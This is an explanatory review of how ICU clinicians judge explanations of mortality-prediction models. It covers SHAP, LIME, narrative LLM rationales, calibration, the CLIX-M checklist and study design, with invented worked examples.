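# How clinicians judge explanations of ICU mortality predictions

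## ICU mortality predictions and the explanations shown with them

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and many of these patients die before they leave hospital. A mortality prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will die within a stated period or stay. Clinicians have had such estimates for decades from severity scores, and newer models learn from electronic health records. Because it is hard to follow how these newer models work, developers often display an explanation beside the prediction, such as a ranked list of the measurements that raised the predicted risk or a short written rationale. Researchers then ask clinicians whether the explanation makes sense and helps.

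### What the models take in and put out

Most of these models use data that the ICU already records. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, built theirs from 2,353 stays in a small public sample of American ICU records; 8.1% of the patients died in hospital. Its inputs, all from the first 24 hours, were demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and the components of a coma score. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predicted in-hospital death among ICU patients with acute heart failure from 18 first-day variables. These included whether the patient was receiving each of four drugs that support the heart or blood pressure. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, instead gave a medical language model the notes that doctors write on admission.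 All three models output one probability for each patient.

ICU records have missing values, so a list of a model's inputs can overstate what anyone knew about a given patient. In the test data that Zhu and colleagues cleaned for their explanations, lactate (a blood marker that often rises when tissues lack oxygen) was missing from 81.5% of rows.

How a clinician might use a mortality prediction depends on where it appears. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) proposes showing a ranked list of patients on the unit's dashboard, for instance after the first 48 hours. Each service would set a threshold above which a nurse or rapid-response team reviews the patient, with no hard alarm, to limit alert fatigue. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* expresses the hope that early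 prognosis will help units prioritise scarce critical-care resources. Severity scores also have uses away from the bedside. Haniffa, Isaam and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, list benchmarking, in which hospitals compare death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, and grouping patients by severity in clinical trials. A ranked list only has to put patients in the right order, but benchmarking and talking to a family about the odds require roughly accurate probabilities.

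The best known of the older scores is APACHE, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation; SAPS, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, is similar. Each uses a published formula to turn a fixed set of measurements, mostly from the first 24 hours, into a risk of death. Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, object that such scores assume a linear relation between predictors and outcome and need periodic recalibration. A machine-learning model can learn, for example, that low urine output matters more when lactate is high. But while a doctor can work out an APACHE score on paper, nobody can do the same for the output of XGBoost, a common method in this field that combines many small decision trees.

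### Discrimination and calibration

A mortality model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who die above those who survive. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% die.

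Take an invented model that sorts 200 patients into three levels of risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 12 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 20 | 50% |

The ranking is good, with an AUROC of 0.80 if ties count as half, but the model predicts 82 deaths and only 36 patients die. These overestimates don't affect a nurse who uses the model to decide whom to see first, but a doctor who tells a family that the risk is 80% misleads them, since half of such patients live. Replacing the three predictions with 4%, 20% and 50% would correct the overestimates without changing the order of the patients, so the AUROC would stay at 0.80. Haniffa and colleagues describe how recalibration does this in practice, by adjusting the model's intercept and rescaling all its weights together.

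One review covered 119 evaluations of ICU mortality models in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly all the models were APACHE, SAPS or a similar score. Discrimination was good in 88.9% of the evaluations and calibration was good in 58.3%. The calibration figure may be too high, because a model passed if the researchers found no significant misfit, and the smallest study to run such a test, with 60 patients, had little power to find one.

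There is much more evidence on the newer models' discrimination than on their calibration. Pradhan and colleagues compared machine-learning models with conventional scores across ten studies and about 500,000 ICU admissions, and report that the machine-learning models' AUROC was 0.04 to 0.19 higher. Some of the comparisons behind that range are weak. In the review's own table of studies, the smallest gap is between a neural network and a decision tree, which is not a severity score. Two other comparisons use SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which Haniffa and colleagues left out of their review because its designers did not intend it to predict death. Pradhan and colleagues could not pool any calibration results because the studies reported them too unevenly.

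Some study designs make poor calibration likely. In one of those ten studies, the researchers modelled a sample of 7,055 patients who died and 7,055 who survived. A model trained on data in which half the patients die will overstate risk in a unit where one in ten dies, unless someone corrects it. *HQML-ICU*, which reviews earlier ICU mortality models, argues that such balancing inflates the reported AUROC, though the harm to calibration is more certain.

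Models with equal AUROCs can also differ in calibration. The neonatal study *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* tested three kinds of model on 5,879 extremely preterm infants, and all three reached an AUROC of 0.757. Their calibration slopes, ideally 1, were 1.07, 1.08 and 1.26. The model with a slope of 1.26 gave predictions that were too low for infants at high risk and too high for those at low risk.

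### An invented patient

This example uses an invented patient and model. The patient is 78 years old and is receiving an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Their lactate is 4.8 mmol/L, their urine output was 600 mL in 24 hours, and their lowest oxygen saturation was 91%. The model predicts a 46% chance of death in hospital.

The explanation shown with that prediction is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. The shares are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% probability, and negative values mean a probability below 50%. The model's average output is −1.99, or 12%.

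| Input | Share in log-odds | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | | −1.99 | 12% |
| Lactate 4.8 mmol/L | +0.65 | −1.34 | 21% |
| Urine output 600 mL | +0.48 | −0.86 | 30% |
| Age 78 | +0.42 | −0.44 | 39% |
| Norepinephrine running | +0.38 | −0.06 | 49% |
| Lowest oxygen saturation 91% | −0.10 | −0.16 | 46% |

### Feature attribution with SHAP

The commonest way to obtain such shares is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Its additivity formula is

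f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the model's output for patient x, φ₀ is the average output, M is the number of inputs and each remaining φ is the share of one input. For the invented patient, −1.99 + 0.65 + 0.48 + 0.42 + 0.38 − 0.10 = −0.16.

SHAP finds the shares by starting from the average output and revealing the patient's measurements one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. The change can depend on which measurements were already revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one division satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing input has a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. SHAP computes the shares by querying the model itself, so the explanation is directly tied to the prediction.

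The shares add up in log-odds, not percentage points, so the same share can change the risk by different amounts. Lactate's share of 0.65 raises the risk by about 9 points if it comes first in the table (from 12% to 21%) and by about 15 if it comes last (from 31% to 46%). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off for LIME, a related method. A linear explanation fits log-odds more naturally, but its coefficients then no longer correspond to changes in the probability that the user sees.

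The shares also depend on what the patient is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference case of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Compared with (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, although the model and its output are the same. The shares also change with how the software handles an absent measurement. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, but ICU measurements are related. Patients on norepinephrine with a high lactate, for example, tend to pass little urine. The shortcut therefore makes the software run the model on combinations that rarely occur. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, mostly outside medicine, in which six attribution methods ranked the inputs to the same predictions so differently that the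 median rank correlation was below 0.5.

A share also does not measure a causal effect. The 0.38 for norepinephrine does not mean that stopping the infusion would make the patient safer. Doctors give the drug to patients who are already in shock. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for ICU sepsis, contains the same warning about vasopressor dose, lactate and mechanical ventilation, any of which may reflect severity or a response to treatment.

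### LIME and attention highlights

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is older than SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME generates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Hou and Wang applied LIME to ICU admission notes by treating each word as an input and colouring the words that pushed the prediction towards death or survival.

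LIME fits its explanation to the predicting model's outputs for those queries, so the explanation is only as faithful as that fit. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, but they concede that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even there. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's default settings do not guarantee that the coefficients sum to the model's output. For the invented patient, a LIME list might rank the measurements in the same order as SHAP without adding up to −0.16.

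Hou and Wang highlighted the top 30% of words by attention weight in their mortality model. Many language models compute these weights, which control how much the model uses each word when processing the others. The highlights come directly from the mortality model, without a second model to explain its predictions. However, an attention weight records how information moved through one part of the network, not how much the prediction would change if the word were removed. Several of the clinicians Hou and Wang surveyed complained that words such as "of" and "with" were highlighted.

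### Counterfactuals, rules and similar patients

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction. Software generates altered versions of the case, usually as close to the original as possible, and runs the model on each one. If the invented model were linear in log-odds, it would give a patient who differed only in having an average lactate a 31% risk of death instead of 46%. Running the model on the altered case confirms what it would predict, but doesn't show that lowering the patient's lactate would lower their risk. An unconstrained search may also return changes that no treatment could make, such as changing the patient's age to 60.

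Rules take the form "if lactate is above 4 and norepinephrine is running, then the risk is high". How closely a rule is tied to the prediction depends on where it came from. When the model is a short list of rules, the explanation and the model are the same. Developers can also extract rules from a complex model by fitting them to its outputs, but these rules only approximate the model, so someone has to measure their errors. A rule from a clinical guideline may be medically sound but have no connection with the model.

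Similar-patient explanations show the clinician earlier cases instead of reasons. Hou and Wang trained a version of their language model to place similar admission notes close together, then retrieved the three nearest patients in the training data whose outcome matched the prediction. For a prediction of death, the clinician therefore sees three patients who died, even if most of the nearest cases survived, so the examples can never contradict the prediction. The examples also may not reflect how the mortality model made its prediction, because the retrieval model may measure similarity differently.

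### Narrative explanations

A narrative explanation is a written rationale for a prediction, now usually generated by a language model. Systems differ widely in how closely the rationale is connected to the prediction. Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 six example notes with their true outcomes, then the new patient's note, and asked for the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome. GPT-4 had no access to the mortality model's workings and built its case for the prediction from the same note.

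Zhu and colleagues gave a language model the first-day data and the predicted probability, then compared the factors it named with the three largest SHAP shares. They used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items two lists have in common by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists of three that share one item score 0.2. The mean overlap was 0.171 with a single prompt and 0.077 with a four-step pipeline that also consulted clinical criteria. Automated plausibility scores were 0.671 and 0.700, respectively. The comparison included only 14 cases, the language model was small, and matching phrases to model inputs took some guesswork. The gap between the two designs may therefore be noise, though the low overlap in both is harder to dismiss.

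Chandrasekaran and colleagues tied the text more closely to the prediction model. Their system computes SHAP shares, then passes them to the language model with the patient's notes, medical terminology and a table of clinical thresholds. The inputs mentioned in the resulting narratives accounted for 94.2% of the SHAP share among the leading drivers. The researchers report that the language model still added information that none of its sources supported. Their published example attributes a low oxygen saturation to probable fluid in the lungs. This may be medically sound, but a SHAP share for oxygen saturation does not show what caused the low reading.

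### Right, faithful and plausible

Whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation is faithful and whether it seems plausible are separate questions, and they call for different evidence.

The invented patient's outcome cannot show whether 46% was right, because 46% is compatible with either outcome. Checking the estimate requires measuring discrimination and calibration across many patients. The SHAP shares cannot show whether the estimate is good, because they add up to 46% whether or not it is.

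Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Clinicians cannot judge it by reading the explanation, because the evidence is in the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues computed an additivity gap, |f(x) − (φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M)|, and found it to be zero to three decimal places. This only checks that the explanation's numbers add up to the model's output. For the invented patient, any five numbers that sum to 1.83 would pass, including a list that gave the whole amount to age. In a harder test in the same study, the researchers changed inputs at random and measured how well the shares predicted the change in output.

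Plausibility is how sensible an explanation seems to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful, though clinicians differ in what they mean by the term. An explanation can be faithful but seem implausible, as the oxygen saturation of 91% shows. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' table of thresholds, 91% or below is abnormal, so a clinician may well doubt a list on which it lowers the risk. But the average lowest saturation in their heart-failure patients was 90.1%, so 91% is slightly better than usual for such patients, and a small negative share could be an accurate report of the model. A narrative that named poor oxygenation among the reasons for concern would seem more plausible but would wrongly present the value as raising the predicted risk.

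The scores in *NEURON* fit that worry, though a language model rated the explanations instead of clinicians. Turning SHAP output into a grounded narrative raised the plausibility score from 0.707 to 0.852, but the faithfulness score only from 0.753 to 0.761.

An explanation can be most useful when it is faithful to the model but implausible to clinicians. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on that dataset would score well in testing but fail in use. A faithful explanation would list the identification number among the features behind the prediction, and any clinician would see that something was wrong.

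## What clinicians mean by plausible, coherent and actionable

A clinician who calls an explanation implausible may mean that it contradicts what they learned in training, or that it is medically sound but wrong for the patient in front of them. Five studies of ICU staff help to separate these meanings. Only one of the five used a mortality model, and their findings about explanations come mainly from interviews and focus groups with 7 to 21 people. None reports asking clinicians to define "plausible", "coherent" or "actionable", so one has to infer what each word covers from what clinicians praised, doubted and asked for.

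### What clinicians want an explanation for

The study of ICU mortality, *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020), comes from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser trained a model to predict in-hospital death 24 hours ahead and designed five trial displays of its SHAP values. Some displays listed measurements individually and others grouped them. Each also included the child's diagnoses, the raw values, and plots of vital signs and laboratory results over time. Twenty-one doctors and nurses from paediatric critical care discussed the model and the displays in three focus groups.

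These clinicians wanted explanations to help them decide whether to believe a prediction, and to learn something about the patient that would help them decide what to do. They checked a prediction by comparing its leading factors with what they knew about critical illness. They also valued high predictive performance. The model's AUROC was 0.94, but this probably overstates its performance, because the researchers used data up to 24 hours before death for children who died, and everything up to discharge for survivors, when most were presumably well.

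For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six ICU and four emergency clinicians in Toronto about hypothetical tools for tasks other than mortality prediction. The ICU clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a model that ranked a patient as high-risk although the patient looked well. Both groups saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, so they wanted it to name clinical features that fit evidence-based practice. They did not expect perfect predictions and would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it fell short. The researchers had chosen people who already knew something about machine learning, and other clinicians may be less tolerant of a model's shortcomings.

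Developers and clinicians can want different things from an explanation. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed a year-long design project in a neurological ICU in Zurich. The tool predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. Of the study's 112 participants, 95 answered a survey, and only four people in the project were developers. The developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, a goal Bienefeld and colleagues call model interpretability, so they added SHAP shares for every signal over time. The clinicians wanted to know whether the result made sense for the patient, which Bienefeld and colleagues call clinical plausibility. One senior doctor, looking at a day of high predicted risk, asked what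 the team had done that day, whether the patient had gone on to develop ischaemia, and whether a drug to lower the pressure in the skull would have reduced the risk.

They conclude that SHAP shares did not help the clinicians, whereas the Pittsburgh groups found such displays useful. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the senior doctor in Zurich accepted a simple bar chart of the factors known at admission but objected to a heat map of shares that changed by the hour ("I am not a mathematician"). The complaint seems to be about how much the display showed and in what form, so it is weaker evidence against feature attribution in general.

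### Plausibility: medical knowledge and the patient in the bed

Clinicians check an explanation against medical knowledge. One resident doctor in Zurich accepted high grades on two standard scales for brain haemorrhage as reasons for a high risk, because clinical studies had linked them to delayed ischaemia. The resident knew of no such link for a raised white blood cell count and wondered whether it was a random correlation. Bienefeld and colleagues observe that when a result agreed with established knowledge, clinicians could trust it without understanding how the model had reached it. This kind of trust does not protect them from an explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

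Clinicians also check the explanation against the patient. The Pittsburgh participants discussed a high predicted risk that came from a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. A low score is usually a bad sign, but if the child was sedated and on muscle-paralysing drugs at the time, the score reflects the drugs. The explanation then does not hold for that child, even though the score is accurate and the factor agrees with medical knowledge. Participants suggested adding medications to the model's inputs.

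Much of what clinicians know about a patient never reaches the model. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, held two group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an ICU in Bristol. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is ready to leave the unit. The participants stressed "end-of-bed" information, which a clinician gets by looking at the patient in person. A patient with delirium, for example, may need constant attention to stay safe, which is hard to capture in data. One nurse pointed out that a textbook blood pressure is abnormal for some groups of patients. No consultants, the most senior doctors, took part. In Zurich, though, a senior doctor made a similar point about the ischaemia tool, which could not register that a patient could no longer move an arm.

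Because of this second check, plausibility depends on what the person judging the explanation knows. A clinician who reads about the low coma score but not the sedation will find the explanation plausible.

### Coherence: fit between factors and over time

Clinicians usually read a list of risk factors as a whole. A doctor in Bristol described going through a patient's charts and "totting up organ systems" to work out what was happening. Some of the Pittsburgh participants did the same with the mortality model's output, and recognised a set of risk factors as signs that several organs were failing at once. An explanation is coherent when its factors support a single account of the illness, or at least do not contradict each other. A list can be incoherent even if every item on it is plausible. For example, high lactate and low urine output are both signs of poor circulation, so a third factor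 that implied good circulation would need explaining.

An explanation also has to fit the patient's course over time. ICU clinicians in the Toronto study wanted to see which change in the patient's state had led to the prediction, and the Bristol group preferred trends to isolated values. In Pittsburgh, one of the mortality model's inputs was whether creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Participants found that hard to interpret without the lowest value, the current value and the size of the rise. They also wanted to see trends in the predicted risk. A child whose risk had been high for several days might worry them less than one whose risk was lower but had recently gone up.

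Tonekaboni and colleagues add a requirement they call consistency. An explanation should change visibly when the prediction changes, but not merely because developers built the model or the explanation method differently. Consistency is hard to guarantee because different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently.

Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, tested how much such disagreement bothers clinicians. Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs looked at a prototype that warns of deterioration, not death, up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, they saw two lists of three factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm came first on one list and was missing from the other. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it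 differently.

The disagreement did not trouble most participants. Three of them noted that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. These clinicians were going to examine the patient anyway, so they had less need than a developer to know which list described the model better. But every prediction they saw was correct, so the study can't show whether they would tolerate conflicting explanations of a false alarm. Three participants also warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion, which suggests their tolerance has some limit even when the alarm is right.

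Coherence therefore depends more on whether an explanation fits the patient's story than on whether different methods agree. Twelve of the 14 participants said they trust an explanation when it matches their own mental model of the case.

### Actionability: something to check or do

Actionability covers more than treatment. Clinicians in Toronto had in mind follow-up that ranged from checking on the patient to ordering another blood test or choosing an intervention. They cared less about explanations that improved their understanding of the model but didn't change their work. One nurse in Rahman's study wanted the alert to show sepsis as the likely trigger instead of a temperature or heart rate, because a suspected condition gives staff more to act on than one abnormal number.

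Whether an explanation is actionable depends partly on how quickly clinicians can use it. In the Zurich focus group, a senior doctor wanted to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that counterfactuals and similar patients are of little use when an ICU team has to act fast, and that they add to mental load. In other circumstances, some of their participants wanted to see similar patients to find out what earlier teams had done and how it turned out. But patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways, so "similar" would have to be defined to suit the question.

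Clinicians also disagree about how far an explanation should go in telling them what to do. Several Pittsburgh participants wanted the mortality display to include ways to reduce the risk. A doctor in Bristol was "really uncomfortable" with a system that recommended an action, and worried that a list of three options would stop people thinking of a fourth. The Bristol group preferred to see factors that supported a conclusion, or possible actions presented only as options. The tasks may partly explain the difference, because a high risk of death calls for a response in a way that readiness for discharge does not.

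A general prediction of death is also hard to act on because it doesn't specify the likely cause, so the team has to rely on the explanation for clues about what to investigate. The Pittsburgh participants suggested predicting deaths from a particular disease or event, such as a cardiac event, which would narrow down what to look for.

### Where the three qualities conflict

Age is a plausible reason for a high risk of death, but clinicians can't treat it. Tonekaboni and colleagues use it as an example of a factor that may not be worth highlighting, even when the model relies on it, if the next step would be the same at any age. A senior nurse in Rahman's study similarly said that pointing out length of stay adds little, because staff already know that patients who stay longer run a higher risk of complications. An explanation can also be plausible and coherent but arrive too late to act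 on, as when an alert concerns a patient already on the way to surgery.

A factor that clinicians can change may not be a cause of the outcome. Bienefeld and colleagues considered letting clinicians alter a patient's values to see how the predicted risk would change, but they saw a danger in it. If a doctor lowered the creatinine value on the screen and the score fell, the doctor might conclude that improving kidney function would prevent ischaemia, even though a model trained only on correlations cannot show this. Such an explanation looks more actionable than a list containing age and length of stay, but it is more likely to mislead.

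### Why odd factors lower credibility

The Pittsburgh participants trusted the mortality model less when it relied on counterintuitive risk factors or when a prediction was based on outliers or erroneous data. Their reaction is reasonable, because a counterintuitive factor can appear in a prediction for several reasons, and a busy clinician can't quickly tell which one applies.

One cause is a mistake in the record. Suppose someone types a lactate of 48 instead of 4.8, and the model returns a very high risk of death. A faithful explanation would give lactate far more weight than anything else. The clinician would look at the value, reject the prediction and correct the entry. Participants in Pittsburgh used the plots of raw measurements to investigate values that looked suspicious. The explanation would have helped the clinician find the error, but a clinician rating its credibility would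 give it a low score.

An odd factor may also be a chance correlation. The Zurich researchers had data on only 143 patients, and their software picked the most predictive measurements from a longer list of laboratory results. With so few patients, some of those measurements may have looked predictive only by chance, so the resident had good reason to be suspicious of the white blood cell count.

The pattern may also be real but new to the clinician. A senior doctor in Zurich noticed that creatinine kept appearing among the reasons for a high risk of ischaemia, although the doctor knew of no published evidence for the link. This made the tool hard to trust, but the doctor added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker. The developers hoped for discoveries of this kind, while most clinicians wanted the tool to rely on established evidence.

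Bienefeld and colleagues warn that insisting explanations agree with clinicians' existing beliefs risks confirmation bias. They cite a sepsis warning system, described by Henry and colleagues, whose alerts had to wait until patients showed symptoms because clinicians did not trust them earlier. This delay made the alerts much less useful.

Clinicians can find an unexpected explanation plausible if they can see how it might be true. Four participants in Rahman's study said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view of a patient as well as support it, and one senior doctor said that it would make them rethink. A clinician who had never considered a link between two measurements may find it plausible once they think of a mechanism, and supporting information such as the raw values and their timing can help them think of one.

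### Why physicians and nurses ask for different things

In the Pittsburgh mortality study, physicians wanted explanations that helped them decide which patients to see first, judge how each one was doing and spot worrying findings. Nurses wanted alerts to important changes, and information that would help them intervene or justify asking a physician to come. Nurses tended to prefer a short, fixed display grouped by type of assessment, while physicians liked to explore the data. Several nurses also asked for trends and for the baseline risk. Knowing that the usual risk is 2%, for example, makes a predicted risk of 40% easier to interpret.

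The division of work probably explains much of this. A physician usually covers several patients and decides on diagnosis and treatment, so it helps to know who is sickest and why. A nurse spends the shift with one or a few patients and is likely to notice a change first, but needs a physician's agreement for many treatments. For the nurse, "urine output has halved since noon" is actionable because it is a good reason to call the physician. The physician then needs to know what might have caused the drop.

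The evidence for the contrast is thin, however. Barda and colleagues scheduled their focus groups around people's availability, and all the nurses ended up in the same session, so some of the apparent difference between professions may reflect how each session's conversation went. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied predictions of deterioration among hospital inpatients in general. According to *Bridging the Gap*, a review that summarises their interviews with 17 nurses and prescribing clinicians, the two groups had largely the same perceptions of trust but differed in how understanding a system related to trusting it.

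Experience may matter as much as profession. Rahman reports that junior clinicians would use explanations to learn, while senior ones would use them mainly when a prediction surprised them. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, so this too is a suggestion that needs testing.

### How the CLIX-M checklist defines the terms

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, turned ideas like these into a checklist for people who develop or review explanations of clinical predictions. The 14-item checklist for explainable AI (XAI) applies to clinical prediction in general, not only ICU mortality. Clinicians rate three of the items, the clinical attributes, on four-point scales.

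| Attribute | What the clinician judges | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | Whether the explanation bears on the clinical task, without redundancy or confusion | Very irrelevant; very relevant |
| Coherence | Whether it agrees with background knowledge, expert beliefs and clinical consensus | Very incoherent; very coherent |
| Actionability | Whether it helps the user to take safe, informed action that suits the situation | Not actionable; highly actionable |

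In CLIX-M, "plausibility" means all three attributes together, judged for the case at hand. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the ratings, except to get a general impression of usability, because each attribute is a separate concept. They set no pass mark, since what counts as good enough depends on the purpose. They recommend asking several experts because clinical reasoning varies.

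These definitions do not match how ICU clinicians talk. Coherence in CLIX-M is close to what clinicians in the interviews meant by plausibility, and the checklist's main table labels the item "reasonableness". None of the three attributes directly covers whether the factors fit one another. A separate item on narrative reasoning covers the link with the patient's course over time, but it has no rating scale. Treating actionability as part of plausibility is also a problem for factors such as age, which clinicians find entirely believable but cannot change. Two studies that both report "coherence" may therefore have measured different things, so readers need to see the exact question clinicians answered in each.

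CLIX-M also rates modifiable causes as the most valuable, while giving some value to factors that nobody can act on. It recommends that dashboards for clinicians display only highly relevant, actionable variables. Length of stay could appear as optional context. This keeps the display short but makes it less complete. If developers removed age from the invented patient's list, the remaining shares would add up to a risk of 36%, and the display would not explain the other 10 percentage points of the predicted 46%. Developers could avoid this by showing one combined share for all the factors they leave out.

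The checklist draws on the interview studies, so it does not independently confirm them. Its designers used Tonekaboni and colleagues' work and their own interviews, and Rahman states that the Australian ICU study contributed to it. They describe the checklist as provisional and plan to refine it with a wider panel of experts. Other researchers already use it, sometimes to justify claims it can't support. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, which concerns blood sugar prediction in diabetes, had clinicians compare the model's decision paths with standard protocols and searched the literature for support. It then reports satisfying the CLIX-M "requirement" for plausibility and ruling out coincidental correlations. CLIX-M sets no threshold for plausibility, and a pattern that agrees with protocols and published findings can still be a coincidence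 in a particular dataset.

### The three words applied to the invented patient

The hypothetical 78-year-old patient has a 46% predicted risk of dying in hospital, compared with an average of 12%. A clinician might judge the five factors as follows.

| Factor and its effect on the risk | Plausible? | Coherent with the rest? | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 4.8 mmol/L, raises it | Yes | Yes, it suggests poor circulation | Yes: repeat the test and look for the cause |
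| Urine output 600 mL, raises it | Yes, unless the patient has long-standing kidney failure | Yes, poor circulation reduces urine output | Yes: check for a blocked catheter and assess the kidneys |
| Age 78, raises it | Yes | Yes, but it tells little about the current illness | No treatment, though it may bear on the goals of care |
| Norepinephrine running, raises it | Yes, as a sign of shock | Yes, it fits the lactate and the urine output | Yes: look for the cause of the low blood pressure |
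| Lowest oxygen saturation 91%, lowers it | Doubtful | Unclear, as the lungs may be less affected than the circulation | Yes: check the reading and how much oxygen the patient is getting |

Lactate, urine output and norepinephrine together describe shock, so the core of the explanation is coherent. But all the values come from a single period, so the explanation doesn't show whether they are rising or falling. If lactate was 9 mmol/L six hours ago, a reading of 4.8 means the patient is responding to treatment, and a doctor may think 46% is too high. If it was 2, lactate is rising and the doctor has reason to act quickly. The list of shares would be identical in both cases if the model uses only the latest value.

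A clinician who doubted the negative share for oxygen saturation would want to know how much oxygen the patient needed to reach 91%, because 91% is far more worrying in someone on a high ventilator setting than in someone breathing room air. Showing the typical lowest saturation for patients in the unit would also help.

Norepinephrine is the easiest factor on the list for staff to change, but its share of the prediction does not measure the effect of stopping the infusion. The sensible response is to find out why the patient needs the drug, and the explanation helps with that only if the clinician already knows to read norepinephrine as a sign of shock.

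## Choosing clinicians, cases and comparison conditions

How plausible an explanation seems depends on who is judging it, so the choice of participants can change a study's result. The comparison condition also matters, because if clinicians do better with an explained prediction than with no prediction, the improvement may come entirely from the prediction.

### Who takes part

For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 ICU doctors (31 consultants, 42 middle-grade doctors and 13 juniors) for an experiment on drug and fluid doses in sepsis. Years of experience had almost no relation to how closely the doctors followed the model's suggestions. The researchers used a convenience sample, taking whoever was willing and easy to reach, and doctors who volunteer for a study of AI may be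 unusually interested in it.

Expertise may matter more in other tasks. Nagendran and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved accuracy among doctors who did not specialise in reading X-rays but not among specialists. A study of trainees could therefore overstate the benefit to consultants. Researchers also learn little about nurses from a study of doctors, because nurses may use the same prediction differently.

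Online panels are cheaper and larger than groups of clinicians. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) paid members of the public, recruited through the website Prolific, to solve mazes with a model's help. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, for instance by highlighting where the model's route crossed a wall. Anyone can see that kind of mistake, but it takes clinical training to realise that sedation accounts for a low coma score. An online panel can therefore show how people respond to mistakes they notice, but not whether clinicians would notice the mistakes in a mortality explanation.

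### Vignettes and live use

Vignettes let researchers show the same patient to many clinicians, change only the explanation, and include wrong predictions without endangering anyone. Nagendran and colleagues took 24 patients from an American ICU database and presented their data in a format similar to British hospital records. But the doctors in the study could not see the patients or watch how they responded to treatment.

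Studies of live use involve real patients but give researchers less control. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinic visits with and without an AI tool that flags possible errors. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common and treatment errors 12.7%. The study also examined the induction period, when staff were new to the tool. The error figures are for the whole tool, so they cannot show how much its explanations contributed.

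Some specialties can combine the two approaches. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, and no radiologist reported recognising one. ICU researchers can't do the same with an invented patient, because staff would notice that the patient wasn't on the unit.

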